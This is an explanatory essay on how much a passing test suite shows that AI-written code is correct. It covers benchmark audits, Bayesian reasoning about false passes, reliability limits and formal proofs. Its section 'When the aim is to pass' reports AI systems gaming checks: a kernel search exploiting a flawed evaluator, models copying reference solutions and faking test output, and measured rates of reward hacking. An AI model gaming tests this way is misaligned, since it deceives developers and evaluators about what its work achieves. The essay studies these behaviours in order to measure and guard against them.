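OpenAI found far more problems in the same benchmark when it audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, the tests or the description had a serious flaw. Tests in 35.5% of the tasks required particular implementation details, and tests in 18.8% checked for behaviour missing from the description.

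One of these tasks concerned a SymPy function that solves a type of equation. The original fix dealt with three separate issues, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

The results from METR and OpenAI differ mainly because they selected their cases in different ways. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500, and the audit didn't cover tasks outside OpenAI's selection.

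A pass on an unfair test can also be suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from a later version of Django. Models trained on the original fix had an advantage over models that had only the description.

Newer evidence also suggests that overly strict tests are common. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, two language models judged the tests too strict in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. Another model then loosened those tests, and 61% of the patches that had failed only those tests passed. Some of these patches may still have been wrong, since 29% of such patches also passed when the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

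### What high scores show about current models

The patches in these studies mostly come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models' patches pass their tests far more often, but a higher pass rate doesn't show how many of the passing patches are correct.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers identified weak tests, which can accept an incomplete fix, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. AI agents working under human supervision did so in 4.1%.

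*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. One removed task involved a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or found anything would pass.

On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. To check a repaired description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution wrote a patch from the new text, and the patch had to pass the hidden tests. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. The researchers also confirmed that every reference patch passes and that an empty patch always fails. None of these checks shows that the tests would reject a nearly correct patch, which is the kind of wrong patch a strong model is most likely to write.

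Weak tests are probably more common than the audits suggest. When a model fails, people investigate and may discover that a test was unfair, but they have less reason to look when it passes. Yu and colleagues used SWE-ABS to search for weaknesses and strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had similar success with a sample of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro.

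An agent can also pass without solving the problem. In one round of checks, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. Copied code may be correct, so this mainly exaggerates the model's ability. A more serious problem was that, under the original grading set-up, a script could get full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The new version grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, where such a replacement has no effect.

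### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main results for passing code range from 11% to more than half, but they aren't repeated measurements of one quantity.

| Study | What counted against a passing program | Share of passing programs | How the rate could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, EvalPlus | A different answer from the corrected reference | 14% for GPT-4 | Too low if the extra tests still miss faults |
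| AlphaCode team, HumanEval | A person judged it wrong | 30% | Too high for a strong model with one attempt |
| Wang and colleagues | Certain error, estimated from a sample | 11% | Too low, because undecided patches count as right |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | Error confirmed by two reviewers | 15.7% | Too high for the whole benchmark, because it covers only tasks with known weak tests |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | Failure on a stronger test | 19.8% | Too high if new tests demand too much, too low if they miss faults |
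| Chong and colleagues | Two people judged it wrong | At least 52% for GPT-4o | Too high for suites that test the requested change |
| METR | A maintainer would not merge it, after adjustment | About half | Too high as a rate of wrong behaviour, because it includes poor style |

Of the 877 patches Wang and colleagues examined, 7.8% failed existing tests, an estimated 11.0% were wrong, and 29.6% differed from the reference. These figures measure different things, so their average, about 16%, would be meaningless. Averaging across studies would have the same problem, and would also mix short functions with patches to large projects, and single attempts with the best of 200.

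To estimate the rate for their own code, readers would do better to start from the study that most resembles their situation. For a bug fix with a dedicated test in a well-tested Python project, the closest figures are the 11% and 19.8% from SWE-bench Verified. For a change to an old C program whose suite doesn't test that change, Chong and colleagues' results are a better warning, although a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o.

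## How much does a pass raise the probability that a program is right?

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on the model and the tasks as well as the tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 600 of them correct, and the tests pass 98% of the correct programs and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 588 correct programs and 80 wrong ones pass, so about 88% of the 668 passing programs are correct.

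Suppose the same model then attempts 1,000 harder tasks and gets only 100 right. If the tests have the same error rates as before, 98 correct programs and 180 wrong ones pass, so only about 35% of the passing programs are correct. This share is lower than before because the model wrote many more wrong programs.

In general, let *r* be the probability that a program is correct before anyone tests it, which statisticians call the prior. Let *c* be the share of correct programs that pass, and *w* the share of wrong programs that pass. A program is correct and passes with probability *rc*, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *r*)*w*. So

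P(correct | pass) = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*w*).

This is Bayes' theorem. If *w* is zero, the check is sufficient and the formula gives 100% for any prior above zero. If *c* and *w* are equal, a pass leaves the prior unchanged. The table gives the probability that a passing program is correct when *c* is 98%.

| Correct before testing | 20% of wrong programs pass | 5% pass | 1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
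| 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 35% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by *c*/*w*, which is 4.9 in both examples above. Odds of 3 to 2 become about 7 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 become only about 1 to 2. A program that passes the same test suite is therefore much less likely to be correct if the task is harder. For a passing program to have a 95% chance of being correct, the tests could let through at most 7.7% of wrong programs if the prior is 60%, but only 0.6% if it is 10%.

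### Two rates with one name

Researchers use the term "false-positive rate" for both *w* and the share of passing programs that are wrong, so the two are easy to confuse. In both examples *w* is 20%, but 12% of the passing programs are wrong in the first and 65% in the second. Most of the rates in the last section are shares of passing programs that are wrong, so they would change if the same tests were run on a different model's programs.

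*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measures *w*, the share of wrong solutions that pass. Extra generated tests cut the average from 8.27% to 2.11%. If correct programs always pass and a program has a 10% chance of being correct before testing, the extra tests raise the probability that a passing program is correct from 57% to 84%.

The extra tests also rejected some known correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems. But if *c* fell from 100% to 90%, the 84% would drop only to 83%. As long as *c* stays far above *w*, false rejections discard correct programs but barely lower the probability that a passing program is right.

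Nobody knows *r* for a new task, but the overall pass rate gives an estimate of it. If a share *q* of a model's attempts pass, then *q* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*w*, and therefore

*r* = (*q* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

With *c* at 98% and *w* at 20%, a pass rate of 66.8% implies that 60% of the attempts are correct. A pass rate of 20% implies that none are correct, because wrong programs alone would produce that many passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a similar method of measuring a check's errors before deciding how far to rely on it.

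*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives measured values for all three quantities. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, and counted a program as correct if it also passed EvalPlus's much longer test suite. On easy tasks, which the model got right at least half the time, 87% of its programs were correct. On hard tasks, 13% were. All of the correct programs passed the original tests, as did 25% of the wrong ones. By the formula, a program that passes has a 96% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 37% chance on a hard one.

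That calculation simplifies by using one value of *w* for both kinds of task. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the strength of a check can differ from one request to the next. It can also differ between models. A better model raises *r*, but it may also raise *w*, since its mistakes may be subtler and pass more often.

The starting point of a task also affects how often a passing program is wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 passing patches that differed from the reference fix and found four wrong (1.85%). For LiveCodeBench, where models write whole programs, the paper gives a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101. It suggests that passing patches are wrong less often because debugging starts from a nearly correct program, so the tests only have to catch errors in the model's changes. Both samples are small, but the explanation fits the formula.

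### What a run of clean tests shows

The formula treats all wrong programs the same, although one may fail constantly and another once in a million uses. For many purposes, the failure rate matters more than whether the program is perfect.

As with repeated simulator runs, a program that fails with probability *p* on an input drawn from real use passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* tests pass, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this probability less than 5%. The boundary is

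*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000 it is below about 0.1%.

The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above 3/*n* would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. To get that probability we would need a prior, as before.

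The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent draws from the inputs that the program will meet in use. Three thousand orders from one customer may say little about the next customer.
- The failure rate stays the same. If the shop starts to sell overseas, the old tests no longer represent its orders.
- The oracle detects every failure.
- Nobody changes the program after the tests. A repaired program is a new program, and its count starts from zero.
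- Nobody chose the program because it passed these tests.

Most test suites don't meet the first assumption. EvalPlus averages 764 tests per task, so 3/*n* is about 0.4%, but a passing program could fail far more or less often than that in real use. Robo-Instruct's 100 clean runs put an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, but only in the worlds its simulator generates.

Testers often have a good reason not to pick tests at random. A tester who picks days at random needs almost 4,400 tests for a 95% chance of catching the date function that mishandles only 29 February, while a tester who thinks of leap years needs just one. Chosen tests are usually better at finding faults, but they don't give a failure rate.

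*w* also depends on how often the wrong programs fail. With *n* random tests, *w* is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the wrong programs that a model writes, where *p* is the fraction of inputs on which a program fails. A program that fails on 10% of inputs has a 12% chance of passing 20 tests, while one that fails on 0.1% of inputs has a 98% chance. With 1,000 tests, the first program has almost no chance of passing, while the second has a 37% chance. More random tests therefore soon remove the programs that fail often, and the wrong programs that remain are mostly ones that rarely fail, which may be good enough for a shop's website.

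### Why tests cannot show very high reliability

Some systems need much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the most often quoted figure for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. They calculate that at this rate, each of an aircraft's many critical flight systems would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

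For software that runs continuously, the rule of three applies to hours instead of tests. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate, and that the observer starts out with no opinion about the rate. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then

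*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

If *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could reach a stronger conclusion, but after a short test, nearly all of the confidence would come from that prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a team needs a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand hours. To conclude that the program meets this requirement, the team essentially has to believe that it does before testing begins.

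Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take 114 years, and few projects can afford even ten copies of such equipment.

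Faster testing can help if the program handles few inputs. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure rate per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that handled one input a month would need far less testing, and the expected time falls to 16 days at a tenth of a second per test. But Butler and Finelli point out that slow systems usually take longer to handle each input, and that judging whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

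Fixing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time between failures rose as its developers fixed faults. Total testing time was 22 times the estimated average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

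A repair can also introduce a new fault. This matters for AI agents that edit a program until its tests pass, because any test that passed before the last edit was run on a different version of the program.

Statistical testing is still useful. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends it but also recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A developer who needs a failure rate below one in 1,000 can run 3,000 representative tests, if there is a way to judge the results.

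### Trying again until something passes

The rule of three assumes that nobody picked the program for passing the tests, but developers who generate programs until one passes do exactly that.

If attempts at a single task are independent, making more of them raises the probability that some program passes, but not the probability that the first program to pass is right. Let *d* be the probability that an attempt fails the tests. The probability that the first pass comes on attempt *k* is *d*ᵏ⁻¹*rc* with a correct program and *d*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *r*)*w* with a wrong one. The probability that the passing program is right is the first of these divided by their sum. The factor *d*ᵏ⁻¹ cancels, which leaves the same formula as for a single attempt.

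If the model cannot solve the task at all, *r* is zero and every pass is false. With a false-acceptance rate of 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one pass in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A developer who sees only the program that passed would have no sign that anything was wrong, but seeing the 49 others would provide a clue, because a pass rate near *w* suggests that the model may not be able to do the task.

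Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake. If the tests catch that mistake, 50 attempts achieve little more than one attempt would. If the tests miss it, the first attempt already gives a false pass.

On a mixed set of tasks, later passes are less trustworthy than earlier ones because the model solves most of the easy tasks in a try or two, leaving mostly hard ones. We can work this out from the values Stroebl and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B, where 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard.

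| Attempt | Tasks that first pass on this attempt | Share of those passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 84% |
| Second | 15% | 58% |
| Third | 7% | 42% |
| Fourth | 4% | 38% |

With one attempt per task, the model gives a correct program on 56% of tasks and a wrong program that passes the check on 11%. With unlimited attempts, every task gets a passing program, which is correct on 72% of tasks and wrong on 28%. Retrying therefore raises the share of tasks with a correct program by 16 percentage points and the share with a false pass by 17.

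Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a false pass does *h* times as much harm as a correct program does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if a program that passes on that attempt would be correct with probability above *h*/(1 + *h*). When the harm equals the benefit, the threshold is 50%, so in the table it is best to stop after two attempts. When the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80% and it is best to stop after one. At ten times, the threshold is about 91% and it is best not to use the model for this at all. These limits apply even if the computing is free.

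Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. They generated 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model, shuffled the order 1,000 times, and accepted the first program to pass the original tests. When they counted the harm of a false pass as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. The share of false passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

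They also compared weak and strong models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another collection of simple Python tasks. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For some weak models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than the first attempt of GPT-4o, then a leading model. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy by resampling, however many attempts it gets.

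Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write fragile code because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the formula predicts some of the gap. A weaker model has a lower *r*, so a larger share of its passing programs is wrong even if *w* is the same for every model. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, and some of the "wrong" programs failed on cases that the task left unclear, such as what to do with an empty list.

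The models in that study are old, but its argument doesn't depend on them. A current model could get nearly all of HumanEval right on the first attempt, but the same problem would arise on tasks that are still hard for it.

Later work has mostly focused on the quality of the check instead of the number of attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of choosing the best of many samples assume an accurate check, which rarely exists. *T1* (2025) proves for a simple case that a less noisy check makes the chosen answer more likely to be right when there are two or more samples.

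Resampling can keep improving accuracy for longer than the Llama results suggest. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), models wrote both programs and tests over several rounds, and every program ran on every test suite. In several settings, accuracy was still improving after ten rounds. This method compares all the candidates instead of accepting the first one that passes, so it can use information that a single pass or fail leaves out. However, the amount of computation grows quickly, because doubling the number of rounds quadruples the number of runs.

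Adding tests helps much less if the tests share a mistake with the program. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied tests that rest on a false premise about the task. With 64 candidate programs for each task, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 lowered the rate of wrong selections by at most 0.4 percentage points on one benchmark and about three points on another. Two independent tests that each pass 20% of wrong programs would together pass 4%, but if both misread the task in the same way, they could still pass 20%.

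Selecting a program because it passed the tests also breaks the rule of three. Passing 20 out of 20 tests normally rules out a failure rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Suppose a model writes 50 programs that each fail on 20% of inputs, and that they fail independently. Each has only about a 1.2% chance of passing all 20 tests, but the chance that at least one of them does is 44%. The rule applies again if the developer picks a program first and then runs it on fresh tests. If that program fails and the developer picks another, the same tests no longer count as fresh.

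### When the aim is to pass

Independent sampling does not change *w*. A search that learns from earlier passes can raise it, and so can training a model to pass, because both favour any program that passes, right or wrong. The best-known example came from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, in February 2025.

Sakana AI's system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used language models to speed up operations in PyTorch, a machine learning library, by rewriting them as CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. In each round of the search, the models proposed several kernels, and the system compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the ones that matched (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). It then showed the models up to five of the passing kernels, in order of speed, as examples for the next round.

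The company reported that 186 of 250 tasks ran at least as fast as in PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those 186. A few operations appeared to run more than 50 times faster. The company also released over 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company then admitted its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. It apologised and promised a revised paper. Before the announcement, the company had caught the system cheating in another way and thrown out those results, but it had missed this flaw.

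*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the revised paper, reports that some kernels had passed with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. On 200 tasks, the average speedup was 3.13 times with the flawed tasks included and 1.49 times without them. These figures come from a newer version of the system, so they don't directly correct the February results. They suggest that the system could make real improvements, but that the largest speedups were the least reliable.

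Searching for the fastest kernel makes a rare flaw much more damaging. Suppose only one passing kernel in 100 has a false speedup. A passing kernel picked at random then has a 99% chance of having a real one. But a search through 100 passing kernels has a 63% chance of including at least one false speedup, and if that kernel seems 50 times faster, it will rank above every kernel with a real speedup. The search then gives it to the models as an example to improve on.

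Other researchers have since taken more care with such results. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with Sakana AI's archive only after filtering out kernels that gamed the task. The tasks came from a benchmark called KernelBench. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's developers, describes more robust tests and a guideline for checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense.

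The same thing can happen when developers train a model with tests as its reward. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that companies training models this way have begun to encounter reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. Stroebl and colleagues worry that if developers train the next model on every sample that passes, they will also train it to imitate the false passes.

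The measured rates vary widely with the task. GSO is a benchmark that asks models to make real software run faster without breaking it. Its developers report in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the task in ways the correctness tests did not catch. This is the worst case, not an average over models.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that the wording of the prompt, access to the tests and feedback between attempts all changed how often models exploited test cases. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models scored considerably higher when they could see the tests used to grade them, and telling them not to use the tests often made little difference. Part of the gain may be legitimate, since a test can clarify what a task requires, but we can't tell from the scores how much came from fitting the program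 to the tests.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found much higher rates of exploitation on ambiguous problems, whose descriptions don't determine the output that the tests expect. On such a problem, a pass can lower the probability that a program is correct. Suppose the prior is 60% and wrong programs pass 20% of the time, but only 5% of correct programs happen to give the expected output. Then *c* is smaller than *w*, and a pass lowers the probability from 60% to 27%.

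Difficulty has a similar effect. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, rarely on easy problems and mostly on the hardest ones, where the prior is also lowest. On the hard tasks from the start of this section, 10% of programs are correct, and a program that passed had a 35% chance of being correct. If 30% of the wrong programs game the tests and always pass, while the rest still pass 20% of the time, *w* rises to 44% and that chance falls to about 20%. A developer who had measured *w* on an earlier model that didn't game the tests would still believe it was 35%.

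## Can a formal proof certify a program?

If a check accepted no wrong programs (*w* = 0), a pass would be conclusive, no matter how low the prior was or how many attempts the model had made. Formal verification can provide such a check relative to a written specification. A developer states the specification in mathematical language, and a person or a language model writes a proof that the program meets it on every permitted input. A separate program, the proof checker, accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

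### Proving that a function sorts

Call the input list *a* and the output list *s*, both lists of whole numbers. Let |*s*| be the length of *s*, and let count(*v*, *s*) be the number of times *v* occurs in it. A sorting function has to meet two postconditions for every finite list *a*:

- *s*ᵢ ≤ *s*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to |*s*| − 1
- count(*v*, *s*) = count(*v*, *a*) for every whole number *v*

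The first postcondition is that the output is in ascending order, and the second is that it is a permutation of the input. The function needs no further precondition because it should work on any list of whole numbers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes each postcondition after `ensures` and each precondition after `requires`.

This function builds the sorted list by inserting one item at a time:

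```python
def sort(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] <= x:
            i = i + 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

Nobody can trace the loop through every possible list, so the proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop starts and still holds after each pass. Here the invariant is that after *k* items, `result` is in ascending order and contains exactly the first *k* items of the input, equally often. The proof has four steps:

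1. Before the first pass, *k* is 0 and `result` is empty. An empty list is in ascending order and contains exactly the first zero items.
2. Suppose the invariant holds after *k* items, and x is the next one. The inner loop skips every element that is at most x, and stops at the first larger element or at the end. Everything before position i is therefore at most x, and everything from i onwards is larger, because `result` was in ascending order. Inserting x at i keeps the order and adds one item, so the invariant holds after *k* + 1 items.
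3. After the last pass, *k* is the length of the input. The invariant then states that `result` is in ascending order and contains exactly the input's items, which gives both postconditions.
4. The function always finishes. The outer loop runs once per item, and the inner loop raises i each time until it reaches the end of `result` at the latest.

The invariant holds after zero items, so it holds after one, then after two, and so on. The proof's four short steps cover infinitely many lists without anyone having to run the function.

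A formal proof has to deal with every branch in the program's text. For example, a function that sorts every list except [8, 3, 5] needs a line that returns that list unchanged. A proof that the function sorts correctly would have to show that [8, 3, 5] is in ascending order. That would require 8 ≤ 3, so no valid proof exists.

### Who checks the proof?

A written proof like this one leaves small gaps for the reader to fill. In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a proof because many people read it and use it, and that nobody would do the same for long, dull proofs about programs.

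Proof checkers largely answer that objection. Lean and Rocq each have a small core, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so it doesn't matter who wrote it or how many bad proofs a model submitted before it. A kernel can contain bugs, but a presentation on Lean (2026) notes that running independently written kernels exposes bugs when their results differ. Dafny relies on more software, because it translates the program and its conditions into formulas for a large automatic solver.

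If the proof checker works, an accepted proof is sufficient to show that the program meets its specification. This remains true if the model needed many attempts, or if the program was chosen as the fastest of a thousand proved programs.

A correct program fails this check if nobody finds a proof, so passing is not necessary for correctness. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested language models with VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manage their own memory. The models' preconditions and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of attempts verified. Astrogator, Councilman and colleagues' verifier for computer-configuration programs, verified 83% of the correct programs on 21 tasks. False rejections waste time and money, but they don't put a wrong program into use.

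### How well models write proved programs

Models are already fairly good at writing proofs when someone else supplies the specification. Bursuc and colleagues found in 2025 that off-the-shelf models produced a program with an accepted proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny's solver fills in many steps automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues tested models on 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, which are closer to real software than textbook functions are. The best combination of model and agent completed over 80%.

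Scores are much lower on VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark in which models produce complete verified programs in Rust. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) cite published end-to-end scores of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a 687-problem part of it. Their own system, which divides the work among seven agents running Opus 4.7, reached 7.79%. The tasks and models differ from those in the 2025 benchmark, so we can't attribute the whole drop to any one cause. But VeriContest also checks whether the specification rejects wrong outputs, which isn't tested when a model only has to meet a given specification.

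### Specifications that a wrong program can meet

A proof is only as useful as its specification, so a model that writes both can make the proof easy by writing a weak specification. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. Dafny accepts the proof for a function that always returns 0, even though the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is 7.

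They also reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny programs and a verifier checks them, and counted how many of the accepted programs had any postcondition and how many had one that used a definition from the specification.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
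| Accepted programs whose postcondition used the specification's definitions | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition. The verifier had proved that they finish and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but nothing about their answers. The last row is weaker evidence, because a good postcondition doesn't need a separate definition. These figures also reflect the method more than the model, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition and the model copied that pattern. Even with these caveats, the 99.1% figure is badly misleading on its own.

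Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to have a postcondition that uses the specification's definitions. Even so, 11.48% of the proved programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.82% did on VeriContest. Weak or mistaken specifications are probably the main cause, though bad tests or faulty translation into Rust could explain a few of the failures. Although *w* was zero relative to the written specification, it was clearly above zero relative to what the tasks asked for.

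A specification can also repeat the program's mistake. Suppose a model reads the faulty shipping function, which charges 5 for an order of exactly 50, and writes the postcondition that orders above 50 ship free and all others cost 5 to ship. The verifier will then prove the faulty function correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested for this by giving models faulty programs along with their requirements. Most of the specifications did not lead the verifier to accept the faulty program. Among those that did, over half had copied the program's mistake rather than being too loose, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 81.82%. The obvious precaution is to write the specification before showing the model the code.

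Even experts can find it hard to see what a theorem leaves out. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression software with proofs in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of lean-zip's main theorems, which states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. This guarantee is strong and useful, but it would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. Those functions would save no space and couldn't read files compressed by other software. Ruling them out requires another theorem about the compressed format.

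*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that ordinary verification does little to detect a wrong specification, because it checks whether the program meets the specification and takes the specification as given. VeriContest's check turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. It would catch the definition that accepts any non-negative number. But it tries only finitely many outputs, so passing it is again necessary but not sufficient for the postcondition to be correct.

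Councilman and colleagues instead have the user confirm that the specification matches the intent before the verifier runs. Their system, Astrogator, translates the request into a formal language designed to read almost like English, so the user doesn't need to know a programming language to check it. A specification is also often shorter than the program. Astrogator identified 92% of incorrect programs. The method does depend on the user noticing what the specification leaves out, and on the subject being as narrow as configuring computers.

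### Proofs about one kind of failure

Many proofs deliberately cover only part of what a program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent example, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers took the entry points of existing fuzz tests, the places where data goes in, and turned each test into a statement about every input. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

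EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

- **Where:** 239 entry points, not every function in the 123 libraries.
- **Inputs:** any input under 64 MB.
- **Property:** the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.
- **Machine:** a single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves.

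A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that belongs to the program's data. Attackers often use such errors to take over a computer, so ruling them out is valuable. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could test more than a negligible fraction of them.

An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if the condition is false. The proof covers the program's answer only where a fuzz test asserts something about it. An image library that returned a black square for every photograph would never crash, and it could still meet the specification.

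According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib meets its published standard, so the proof covers the correctness of its output as well as the absence of crashes.

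In November 2026, Google DeepMind proved deeper properties of code from the Signal messaging protocol, which encrypts conversations on several popular apps (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. DeepMind's agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but people have to make sure the specifications and descriptions are right, which is a large but feasible job.

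The researchers tried the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, which was a good test of whether the specifications were strong enough. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. Specifications too weak to be useful would have let them pass. The current version passed, and the system found no new flaws.

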